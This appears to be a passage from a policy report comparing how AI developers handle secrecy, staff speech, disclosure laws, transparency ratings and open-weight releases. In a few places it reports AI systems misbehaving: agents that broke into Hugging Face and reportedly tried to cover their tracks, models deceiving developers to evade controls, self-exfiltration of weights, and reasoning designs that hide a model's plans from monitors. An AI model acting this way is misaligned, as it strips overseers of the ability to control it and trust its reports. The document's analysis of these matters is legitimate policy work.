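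Some evidence supports OpenAI. Hundreds of its employees had signed a public petition for slower AI development in July, apparently without losing their jobs, so it does not dismiss everyone who speaks about safety. It also had reason to worry about spying, because a Saudi engineer at the company had been arrested and accused of bugging a room where executives met. Disappearing messages would worry most security teams, because nobody can later check what people wrote. But many people use them for ordinary privacy, and Greenblatt's employer had been authorised to see some of OpenAI's records on the Hugging Face incident.

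On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. They also cited New York Times reporting that two employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers' letter consists of questions and second-hand reports, and no independent investigation has published a finding about the dismissals.

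### Speech rules at other developers

**Anthropic** also used non-disparagement terms, though it says it never tied them to vested equity. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission, that the company had begun removing the terms in June, and that it would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic committed that any non-disparagement clause it offered would let people raise safety concerns and reveal that the clause existed.

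Jacob Coxon tested Anthropic's tolerance when he resigned publicly in September 2026. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. The headline described him as a whistleblower who gave up his equity to leave. However, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that he left two months before his stock options would have vested. He lost options he had not yet earned, as anyone who resigned at that point would have. OpenAI's old agreements had threatened equity that employees already owned, so the two cases aren't comparable.

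**Google DeepMind's** exit terms are not public, apart from what staff have said about non-competes. Its publication review limits what researchers can put in papers but hardly addresses what they can post under their own names. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind people who signed the June 2024 letter, still worked there, so the company tolerated at least some public criticism of the industry. Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google in 2023 to discuss the dangers of AI without having to consider how this affected the company, but he did not say that Google had silenced him.

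**Meta** has publicly enforced a non-disparagement agreement. In March 2025 an arbitrator temporarily barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir about the company, because of the severance agreement she signed in 2017. She had not worked on Meta's language models, but the case shows that the company will use such a clause against a prominent critic. Meta also confirmed in early 2025 that it had fired about 20 employees for leaking.

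In February 2025, **xAI** engineer Benjamin De Kraker posted a ranking on X of AI models by coding ability, placing the unreleased Grok 3 below some of OpenAI's models. He said xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, and he resigned. The post was public, but the account of xAI's demand is his. No documents comparable to Vox's are available on xAI's exit agreements.

No reliable public information exists about non-disparagement terms at DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI or other Chinese developers. Chinese labour law lets employers demand confidentiality and, if they pay compensation, bar senior and technical staff from joining competitors for up to two years. Employees who criticise their company may also have to worry about officials, so the company may not need a strict contract to deter them. The lack of public whistleblowers at these companies is therefore poor evidence that staff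 have no complaints.

### What the law requires

Private agreements matter less when the law requires a company to disclose information or protects employees who disclose it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their strictest rules to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act.

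| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Published July 2025; the EU could enforce the underlying law from August 2026 |
| Security of weights | A public framework that covers unreleased weights | A similar public framework | A security goal covering insiders and non-state attackers; a public summary where it is needed to assess or reduce risk |
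| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 5 days for a serious security breach; between 2 and 15 days for other serious incidents |
| Who gets the report | The state's emergency services office | An office within the state's financial regulator | The EU's AI Office |
| What companies may redact | Trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Similar material | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
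| Protection for staff | Specific protection for employees who work on serious risks | None in the act; the state's general whistleblower law applies | A promise not to retaliate against workers who inform the authorities, besides EU whistleblower law |

The rules differ most on stolen weights. California's SB 53 makes a theft reportable only if it leads to death or injury, while the EU code counts any theft as a serious breach, and also a model copying its own weights out. New York's legislature originally passed a broader rule than SB 53 that covered theft if it increased the risk of serious harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul then largely replaced the bill's text with language modelled on California's.

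California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. SB 53 also requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it. NPR reported that OpenAI's agents had tried to cover their tracks during their hacks in summer 2026, which might meet those conditions. Because of the exemption, the public can't check whether OpenAI filed a report.

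SB 53's protection for staff is strong but narrow. A company may not use a contract or a threat to stop a covered employee from reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If the employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But the act only protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists or to independent evaluators such as METR.

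European law protects more kinds of disclosure. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects workers who go public if the authorities fail to act on a report, or if there is an imminent danger to the public interest. These protections would help a researcher in Paris more than one in San Francisco, where most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff work.

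### Who signed, and what regulators have enforced

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole EU code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright, which is consistent with its lawsuit against California's training-data law. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list the European Commission published that August. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the act and demonstrate its compliance in some other way.

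The penalties in California and New York look modest. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of late 2026, there appear to be no publicly known fines under California's SB 53 or the EU's rules for these models.

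In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with High cybersecurity capability, without the safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI said it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Laws like SB 53 that hold companies to their own policies are harder to enforce when those policies are vague.

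### When the secret is also the warning

The design that The Information attributed to Astra is a trade secret that rivals would want to copy if it improves performance. It could also be dangerous, because if it hides the model's reasoning, developers lose one of their main ways of noticing that a model is planning something harmful. Korbak had been investigating why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, and Balesni was working on commitments between companies to prevent this.

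A researcher in that position who thinks the design is dangerous can tell a manager or the attorney general, and SB 53 may protect the report. But the report must concern a specific and substantial danger, and a loss of visibility that makes some future disaster harder to prevent might not qualify. Federal trade-secret law also protects someone who gives a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law, and building a model that is hard to monitor is not in itself illegal.

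Neither law helps the researcher talk to the people who most need persuading, the staff of competing companies. A company that gave up the design on its own could fall behind, so the companies would have to agree on a limit, and their staff would have to discuss what they were limiting. Removing the technical details, as Balesni says he did, makes such discussions safer for OpenAI but doesn't remove the conflict, because a competitor who learns only that hidden reasoning improved a frontier model would still know that the idea is worth trying.

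Outside evaluators can partly solve the problem by examining the design under a confidentiality agreement and publishing only how much it reduces visibility. This works only if staff know what they may tell the evaluators. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set this out clearly. One of OpenAI's research leaders wrote in an internal memo, which the company gave to NPR, that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

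## Do independent ratings confirm the differences?

Several outside groups score AI developers on a common set of questions, and their results match much of the companies' record. Anthropic and OpenAI disclose more about the risks of their models, DeepSeek and Meta disclose more about how they build them, and xAI discloses little about either. But the raters work mainly from published documents, so they can say much less about security.

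### How the transparency index works

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) hosts the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (Foundation models are general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, that people can adapt to many uses.) The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about what a company discloses, each worth one point. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 34 questions about what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 about the model itself and its risks, and 36 about how people use it and how the company polices that use. They rated one flagship model per company, so Google got no credit for Gemma's open weights and xAI got none for Grok-1's.

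The source of the evidence has changed each year. In 2023 the researchers collected public documents and let companies dispute the scores. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies they contacted wrote their own reports, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). In 2025 only 7 of 23, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to do so. The researchers compiled reports for six others with help from an AI agent and checked its findings.

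In 2025, two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. They settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then correct or add to their disclosures, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Model rated in 2025 | Who compiled the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Claude 4 (closed) | Researchers |
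| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Gemini 2.5 (closed) | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | o3 (closed) | Company |
| DeepSeek | Not rated | Not rated | 32 | R1 (open weights) | Researchers |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Llama 4 (open weights) | Company |
| Alibaba | Not rated | Not rated | 26 | Qwen 3 (open weights) | Researchers |
| xAI | Not rated | Not rated | 14 | Grok 3 (closed) | Researchers |
| Average of all rated companies | 37 | 58 | 41 | | |

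(Wan and colleagues give lower 2025 totals for Anthropic and Meta in one passage. The totals here are the ones that fit their overall average.)

There seems to have been no 2026 edition by early December.

### Why scores from different years don't compare

Average scores rose in 2024 and fell in 2025, which suggests that companies opened up and then closed again, but changes in method explain part of both movements. In 2024, companies began writing their own reports and could include facts they had never published, which they did for 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025, the researchers kept 9 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and reworked the other 36, making several stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing several of its model's capabilities in general terms, but now it had to list those it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that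 disclosed the same things in both years could therefore have lost points.

Rankings within a single edition are safer to use. Among the six companies rated in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI came first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025. Both also gave less informative answers to some of the same questions. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta had once said it trained on 16,000 chips, but for Llama 4 it gave the chip type and total chip-hours but not the number of chips. These examples are better evidence than the fall in total scores that the two companies became more secretive.

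Comparisons between companies in 2025 also need some care. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. Part of that gap probably reflects how open the companies are. Those that wrote reports also did better, by 4.6 points to 3.5, on six indicators that a company can satisfy only by making something public, such as a change log. But some of the gap comes from the method, so DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI might have scored higher if they had taken part fully. Anthropic's lead over Google, OpenAI and Meta is more convincing because Anthropic did not write its own report, although it worked extensively with the researchers on corrections.

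### How DeepSeek released its weights and scored 32

DeepSeek earned only one point directly for publishing R1's weights. It got 2 of the 12 points available for explaining where its data came from, and Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the scorers' reasons.

DeepSeek earned its two points for explaining how and why it used models to generate training examples. It earned no point for saying that it trained V3's base model on web pages and e-books, because it had not made clear whether it collected the e-books itself or took them from an existing dataset, and had not fully described the data it added to turn V3 into R1. Another indicator covers whether a company discloses the name of its web crawler and how website owners can opt out. Someone had asked for the name on DeepSeek's GitHub page and received no answer.

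DeepSeek did better on computing, with 4 of 9 points, more than any other developer compared here. But it got no points for the amount of computing in its final training run, even though it had published chip-hours for both V3 and R1. The index often requires more detail than a company has given, so a company can score zero on something it has partly disclosed.

DeepSeek lost many of its remaining points on what happens after release. It scored zero on usage statistics, the model's impact, monitoring, and safeguards for people who build on the model. Open weights make some of this information harder to collect, because DeepSeek can't count the people who run R1 on their own computers. But it also runs a chatbot and an API, and could report on those.

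A company's total hides large differences in what it discloses. The table below adds up two groups of indicators from the 2025 index.

| Developer | Computing and model design (out of 13) | Risks and safeguards (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 7 | 2 |
| Meta | 5 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 7 |
| Google | 1 | 3 |
| xAI | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 7 |

OpenAI and Anthropic have nearly the same profile, which fits their practice of publishing safety work while keeping their methods private. Their stated reasons for withholding information have also become more alike. In 2023, Anthropic gave only a safety reason for not publishing capabilities research. In 2025, it said that the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary and that it was protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google also told the researchers that revealing how much computing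 it used could expose trade secrets and might help bad actors reverse-engineer its models.

xAI's published prompts did not help it much. It got 3 of the 4 points in the category that includes system prompts, but it also had the joint lowest total of the 13 companies.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, publishes a broader rating, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the index, released in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Grades range from A (4 points) to F (0 points).

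| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Grade for information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Alibaba | D− | 0.87 | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the top three in both indexes, among the companies that both rated. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both sets of raters read many of the same kinds of document, such as system cards and policies, so a company that writes these well will do well in both. One index is about safety, so DeepSeek gets little credit there for publishing its methods. The experts also chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute published only averages, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

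The experts sometimes looked beyond a company's documents. They considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but said Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face and before it dismissed three safety researchers.

### Ratings of security

No independent body appears to have published a rating of each developer on RAND's security levels. The outside estimate of roughly SL3 is for frontier companies as a group.

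The nearest substitute is a July 2025 scorecard from AI Lab Watch (2025), a website run by Zach Stein-Perlman. He assessed whether companies were preparing to protect their weights and code against top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, which is what RAND's SL5 requires. He wanted them to be ready by the time AI greatly speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind scored 5% and Anthropic 3%, while OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek scored zero.

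These figures reflect what the public could learn about preparations for a future threat, so OpenAI's zero does not mean that its weights were unprotected. DeepSeek's zero is particularly hard to interpret, because a company that gives away its main models has much less reason to guard their weights. The two-point difference between Google DeepMind and Anthropic is too small to mean much. Stein-Perlman wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mainly as a collection of information. He stopped maintaining it in September 2025.

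Critics have also examined individual claims. xAI has said that its security is good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its critical model information. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* calls this "very implausible" and criticizes xAI for not justifying it. This is an outsider's judgment, made without an inspection. xAI's own legal complaint against Xuechen Li gives that judgment some support, since the company took 17 days to notice the alleged copying.

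### What the raters can't see

The Stanford index has one indicator about protecting weights, and a company earns the point by describing its measures against theft. Eight of the 13 companies did so in 2025. A company that describes mediocre security can therefore score higher on this indicator than one that keeps excellent security secret.

Wan and colleagues think companies can give this much detail with little or no loss of security. They note that Anthropic and Google both earned the point, although both had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. This is a good argument for disclosure, but it doesn't give raters a way to check whether the measures work.

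None of the 100 indicators covers which employees can read the weights, how publication review works or where staff may travel. OpenAI could abolish information tenting, Google DeepMind could lift its embargo on papers and DeepSeek could return its employees' passports without directly changing their scores. Two of the four dimensions of a developer's posture, internal access and staff travel, are therefore almost entirely missing from the index. Its coverage of disclosure rules is mostly limited to whether a company has published a whistleblower policy, but OpenAI's exit agreements showed how much private contracts can matter too.

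### Do open weights and transparency go together?

Among the 13 companies in the 2025 index, the five with open-weight flagships averaged 50 points and the eight with closed flagships averaged 35. Much of that gap comes from IBM, which scored 95. Without IBM, the open-weight average falls to 39.

Among the seven developers compared here, the order is reversed, with DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaging 30 points and the four closed developers 34. This difference could easily be chance, since 11 of the 35 possible groups of three developers average 30 points or lower. The seven cases are also not fully independent, since DeepSeek and Alibaba got the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators, and Anthropic and OpenAI on 85. The sample is too small to establish a general link in either direction.

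A narrower link has better support. The three open developers took the top three places on computing and model design, which would happen by chance only once in 35 times. But searching enough categories will turn up a striking pattern somewhere, and part of this one is almost automatic, because anyone who downloads a model can see its architecture.

Changes over time are also mixed. The French developer Mistral fell from 55 points to 18 between 2024 and 2025, when its rated flagship model went from open to closed. Meta lost nearly as many points while still releasing weights, but IBM, whose flagship was also open in 2025, gained 31.

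Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, applied the same 24 indicators from the 2025 index to 41 open releases, old and new, to avoid the problem of changing indicators. All 24 concern pretraining, and most are about data and computing. GPT-5.6 drafted the scores, and both researchers checked them. Releases with open weights but limited access to training data and code averaged 5.2 points out of 24. Releases that also gave substantial access to data and code averaged 16.1, partly because that access itself earns points.

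Later models often scored lower than earlier ones from the same developer. Llama went from 10 points to 6 and then 8, while the first three generations of Google's Gemma scored 5, 5 and 4. A lower score does not prove that a developer withheld something. A new report may omit a description that is still accurate, and Islam and Zaman counted older information only if the developer had made clear that it still applied. The indicators also give little credit for explaining new training methods, DeepSeek's main strength. Subject to those limits, DeepSeek's record is the clearest sign that a developer can keep releasing weights while documenting less about its models. Its six entries, from its first language model to V4-Flash in 2026, scored 6, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 3.

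## What explains the different choices?

Ratings show what a developer discloses, but not why. Five explanations could account for the differences between developers.

| Explanation | How it would work | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | A company that sells access to a model loses sales if anyone can run it for free | Sellers of access keep their weights private; companies that earn their money elsewhere may release them |
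| Position | A company behind the leader has less to lose by sharing and more need to attract developers | Companies open up when they fall behind and close when they catch up |
| Beliefs about danger | Leaders hold back what they think people could misuse | Secrecy depends on what a model can do, even when it costs the company money |
| Shocks | A breach, a leak or a rival's release changes leaders' minds | Changes come soon after the event and address the weakness it exposed |
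| Governments | Laws and officials make some choices expensive or impossible | Companies under the same rules behave alike, and change when the rules do |

Comparing companies can't separate these explanations very well. Even if each of the five simply applied to a company or didn't, there would be 32 possible combinations and only seven developers to compare. Several explanations also tend to apply to the same company. Anthropic sells access to its models, is near the front of the race and fears what AI could do, so its closed weights fit three explanations. A change within one company is more informative because the founder and country stay the same, although its business, staff and rivals may all change together. Even then, outsiders learn about its motives mostly from what it chooses to say.

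### What a company sells

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024), in *Old Moats for New Models*, set out the economic ideas behind the revenue explanation. They ask whether companies can control the knowledge they create, and whether newcomers need specialised assets that established companies own, such as data centres. If knowledge leaks easily, the owners of those assets can still profit from it. These owners can therefore give away a model and make money in other ways, but a company whose main asset is the model can't. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) similarly contrasts OpenAI, whose business goal is to have the leading model, with Meta, for which having it may be a means to other goals.

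Open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the revenue, according to Mozilla's figures in Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*. They therefore earn about a twelfth as much as closed models for the same amount of work. The figures don't show how much a particular company would lose by opening its model, since many people who use open models would not pay for a closed one.

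How developers make money may explain some of their choices. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling access, and neither gives away its flagship models. Meta, which earned its money from advertising, gave away Llama. Google also earns most of its money from advertising but keeps Gemini closed, possibly because chatbots can replace web searches and Google, unlike Meta, had a search business to protect. DeepSeek fits the pattern even less well, because it sells API access to the same models it gives away.

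*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) tries to explain choices like DeepSeek's. Jamison and Yu scored the openness of 95 open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, and counted the developers who built on each model every month. They estimate that the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half its cost. They attribute the rest to future benefits, because people who adapt a model produce data, bug reports and ideas that its owner can use in the next one. Each additional 100 such developers was associated with a rise of about 0.05 in the next model's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only Alibaba's Qwen models showed a clear short-term gain, which may be because Alibaba also rents out the computers to run them.

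These estimates depend heavily on assumptions. To calculate the cost of openness, Jamison and Yu assumed that each adopter was worth 2.5 units to a model's owner, but their next step put that value at about 0.03. When they tried repeating the two steps until the figures agreed, the procedure was unstable. The idea that openness is an investment is more believable than the exact fraction, and it fits Liang's view that DeepSeek loses little by publishing. The study leaves out closed models, so it can't show why a company would close one.

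### Whether it is ahead or behind

Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, tested the position explanation on 86 language models, using data from before DeepSeek released R1. The measure of quality was MMLU, a general test marked out of 100. Leaving out the details about each developer, the equation was:

chance of open release = a + b(Q − Q*) + cQ

Q is the model's score and Q* is the score of the best open model at the time. Habibi estimated b at about −0.01, so a model 10 points ahead of the best open model was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open.

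Jamison and Yu found that openness also attracts fewer extra users as models improve. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, they estimated that openness increases adoption for a typical open model, which scores 0.17, but reduces it for models above about 0.43. This may be because the best models are too large for most people to run, as Zuckerberg told investors in 2025.

In theory, a leading developer doesn't always have to be secretive. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a leading developer, a customer that builds a product on its model, and a rival that arrives later. The customer learns to adapt the leader's model by working with it, and much of that knowledge is useless with the rival's model. If the leader publishes more, it helps the customer now but also makes it easier for the customer to switch to the rival.

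If the customer learns little, the leader does best to publish everything, charge a high fee and accept losing the customer later. If the customer learns more, the leader becomes secretive to keep the customer. If the customer learns a lot, the leader can lower its fee and become more open again, because the customer has good reason to stay. This is a mathematical argument, not evidence about any company, and its definition of "openness" includes documentation and tools as well as weights. But it gives a dominant developer a commercial reason to share more than its position alone would predict.

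The record mostly fits the simple explanation. With rare exceptions, the best open models of 2026 were Chinese, according to RedMonk (2026), while American companies led overall with closed ones. xAI has openly released only older Grok models. Azoulay and colleagues suggested in 2024 that open AI might come to depend on a "rogue" technology giant that used openness against other large companies, a fair description of Meta at the time.

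But falling behind doesn't necessarily lead a company to release its models openly. Google and the French developer Mistral both had models to sell. Google had fallen behind by August 2026 and kept Gemini closed, and Mistral closed its flagship model while trailing the leaders.

### Meta closes its best models and opens an older one

Meta is the most useful test because Zuckerberg ran the company throughout and it kept its advertising business. After his July 2025 letter about being careful with open releases, Meta's new laboratory started a family of models called Muse. *Introducing Muse Spark* announced the first of these in April 2026, but Meta did not release the model's weights. *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* followed in July, along with an API for outside developers.

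| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters | Open |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed |
| Mid-October | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters | Open |

Meta's open-source Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026), was small enough that releasing it gave away little. When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3, it would not say whether it would release the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Six weeks later it released Muse Spark Open, which it described as less capable than the closed Muse Wonder (Jiemian News, *Meta发布开源AI模型，核心尖端技术保持闭源*, 2026).

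Revenue explains much of the difference. In 2024 Zuckerberg defended open weights partly on the ground that Meta didn't sell access to its models. By July 2026 Meta was selling access and keeping its best models closed. Meta closed Muse Spark three months before it launched the API for version 1.1, which slightly weakens this explanation, but companies plan products well before they launch them.

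Meta's choices also fit its competitive position. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) placed Muse Wonder among the strongest American models, and Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese open models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. On that assessment, Meta kept the model that gave it an advantage and released one that did not.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives other reasons. Meta wrote that it wanted people to be free to run advanced models anywhere, including at home, and that open releases help safety research. Meta gave this version extra safety training and said that the model met the thresholds in the company's safety framework. Lambert thinks the model is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with that training added, and that the training lowered its score on a general index of ability by about one point.

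Fear of misuse could explain the training and the decision to keep the stronger Muse Wonder closed, but not the licence. The licence requires any company that earns more than $20 million a month to make a separate agreement with Meta before using the model in a product. This protects Meta's income but does nothing to stop criminals. Zuckerberg's wish for people to run advanced models at home doesn't explain why Meta kept Muse Wonder closed.

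Zuckerberg had also reorganised Meta's AI work in 2025 and recruited expensive new researchers, who may have had their own views about openness. The test therefore holds the founder fixed but not all of his advisers.

### OpenAI gives away what rivals already offered

OpenAI sold access to its models, but in August 2025 it gave away the weights of gpt-oss. The revenue explanation fits this release only if the free models cost OpenAI few sales. They probably did, because strong Chinese models were already free and OpenAI kept its better models for paying customers. OpenAI's competitive position helps explain the timing, since DeepSeek had narrowed its lead that January. OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities could have led it to withhold the models, but they don't explain why it chose to release them.

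The position explanation fits later events less well. RedMonk cites a report that Chinese open models rose from 4.5% of business use on OpenRouter in early 2025 to 63% by about August 2026. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and its customers are probably not typical of all businesses, but competition from open models had clearly grown. OpenAI nevertheless seems to have released no successor to gpt-oss.

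Danger is a better explanation here, because OpenAI's recent flagship models had crossed the High threshold for hacking in its own framework. But OpenAI could have trained a weaker model for open release, as Google does with Gemma. It did not, which suggests that something else mattered too, perhaps only that its engineers lacked time.

### Belief or revenue at Anthropic?

Anthropic's leaders think AI could cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic makes its money by selling access to Claude. Either fact would lead it to keep its weights closed and its training methods private. The two explanations predict different behavior only where caution costs the company money.

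A company interested only in revenue would have had little obvious reason to make some of Anthropic's choices. Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022, although the model might have gone on sale before ChatGPT. The company shares safety methods that competitors can use, and in November 2026 it delayed training one model and paused the general release of others.

Each case has a commercial side, though. Safety research attracts staff and may reassure business customers, and Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the delay. A model that Anthropic doesn't sell can also be valuable inside the company. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who answered clearly expected companies to keep a model internal if it could do AI research, while only 20% expected a public release. Some thought that keeping such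 models internal could speed up a company's own research.

This makes the pause on releases weaker evidence of belief than it first appears. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models in capabilities research is better evidence because it gives up some of the internal advantage, though the sacrifice is small.

A developer's beliefs may shape how it makes money, which makes belief and revenue even harder to separate as explanations. People who feared open releases would naturally start a business that didn't need them. Amodei's strategy of staying at the frontier also takes a lot of money, so on his view almost anything profitable can serve safety. A company that mainly wanted the profit and found this argument useful would look much the same from outside. By 2025 Anthropic was citing competitive advantage as a reason for secrecy, so revenue was at least part of the explanation.

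### Do safety reasons follow commercial interest?

Sceptics think AI companies first decide what is profitable and then find a safety reason for it. Habibi's results seem to support them. Once the equation included a model's lead over open rivals, the model's own score made almost no difference to whether its developer released it (the estimate of c was zero). If developers kept models closed because they were dangerous, the more capable models might be expected to stay closed whatever rivals had released.

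That test is not decisive. A developer worried about danger may ask what its model would add to those already public, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and gpt-oss. The answer depends on how far ahead the model is, so concern about danger could produce the same result as concern about sales. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.003, so the data can't rule out that a model scoring 10 points higher was about 6 percentage points less likely to be open. And most of these models came out before developers thought they were close to building anything catastrophic.

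The information companies withhold gives the sceptics better evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The three have given different mixtures of safety and commercial reasons for secrecy, but they compete for the same customers and withhold the same facts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that developers and governments may need to restrict the publication of dangerous algorithmic secrets, but it says that such methods increasingly go unpublished because of commercial interests.

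Commercial interest may also influence safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and found that leading companies increasingly concentrated on pre-deployment work, such as alignment and testing, while paying less attention to problems with models in use. A paper about harm from a current product is worse for sales than one about improving the next product. But companies have access to unreleased models that universities lack, so they may be studying what others can't.

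Companies that argue for openness have commercial interests too. In July, Microsoft (2026) published a letter stating that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security." Microsoft rents out computers that people use to run open models, and Nvidia, which also backed the letter, sells the chips.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that companies sometimes have to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, although this makes their models harder for outsiders to study. But companies can also exaggerate this need. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), industry has long cited intellectual property to argue against transparency in computer security, yet transparency has grown there without crippling the industry.

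A safety reason that suits a company commercially can still be sincere, and the best reply to the sceptics comes from cases where safety and profit conflict. Before OpenAI had anything to sell, its charter gave safety as a reason to publish less, and in August 2026 the company paused some of its training to rebuild its defences. It may have done this partly to avoid a disaster that would ruin its business or a law that would restrict it, so the pause doesn't prove concern for the public, but it does show that danger can change what a company does as well as what it says. The sceptics' account is convincing on why companies hide training details, but much less so on why they pause training.

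### Shocks explain when, but not which way

Some companies have responded to shocks quickly and predictably. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts after someone tampered with them, and OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes after its models broke into Hugging Face. Other responses are harder to predict. After the LLaMA weights leaked, Meta made its next model available to almost anyone. DeepSeek's R1 seems to have pushed OpenAI towards both security and openness, with identity checks for API customers in April 2025 and open weights in August.

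People can also draw opposite lessons from the same event. Brookings' *Why Open-Weight Models Are Crucial for American AI Leadership* uses the Hugging Face incident to argue for open models, because the safeguards in closed models can block requests for help finding and fixing security holes, including requests from people defending their own systems.

Timing is also weak evidence that a shock caused a policy change. Rivals released important models so often in 2025 and 2026 that a policy announced on almost any date would have closely followed a release.

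Conference papers suggest a more gradual change that no single event explains. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell, so the decline probably began before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Yet from 2018 onwards, papers with industry authors generally documented their code, data and methods better than purely academic papers.

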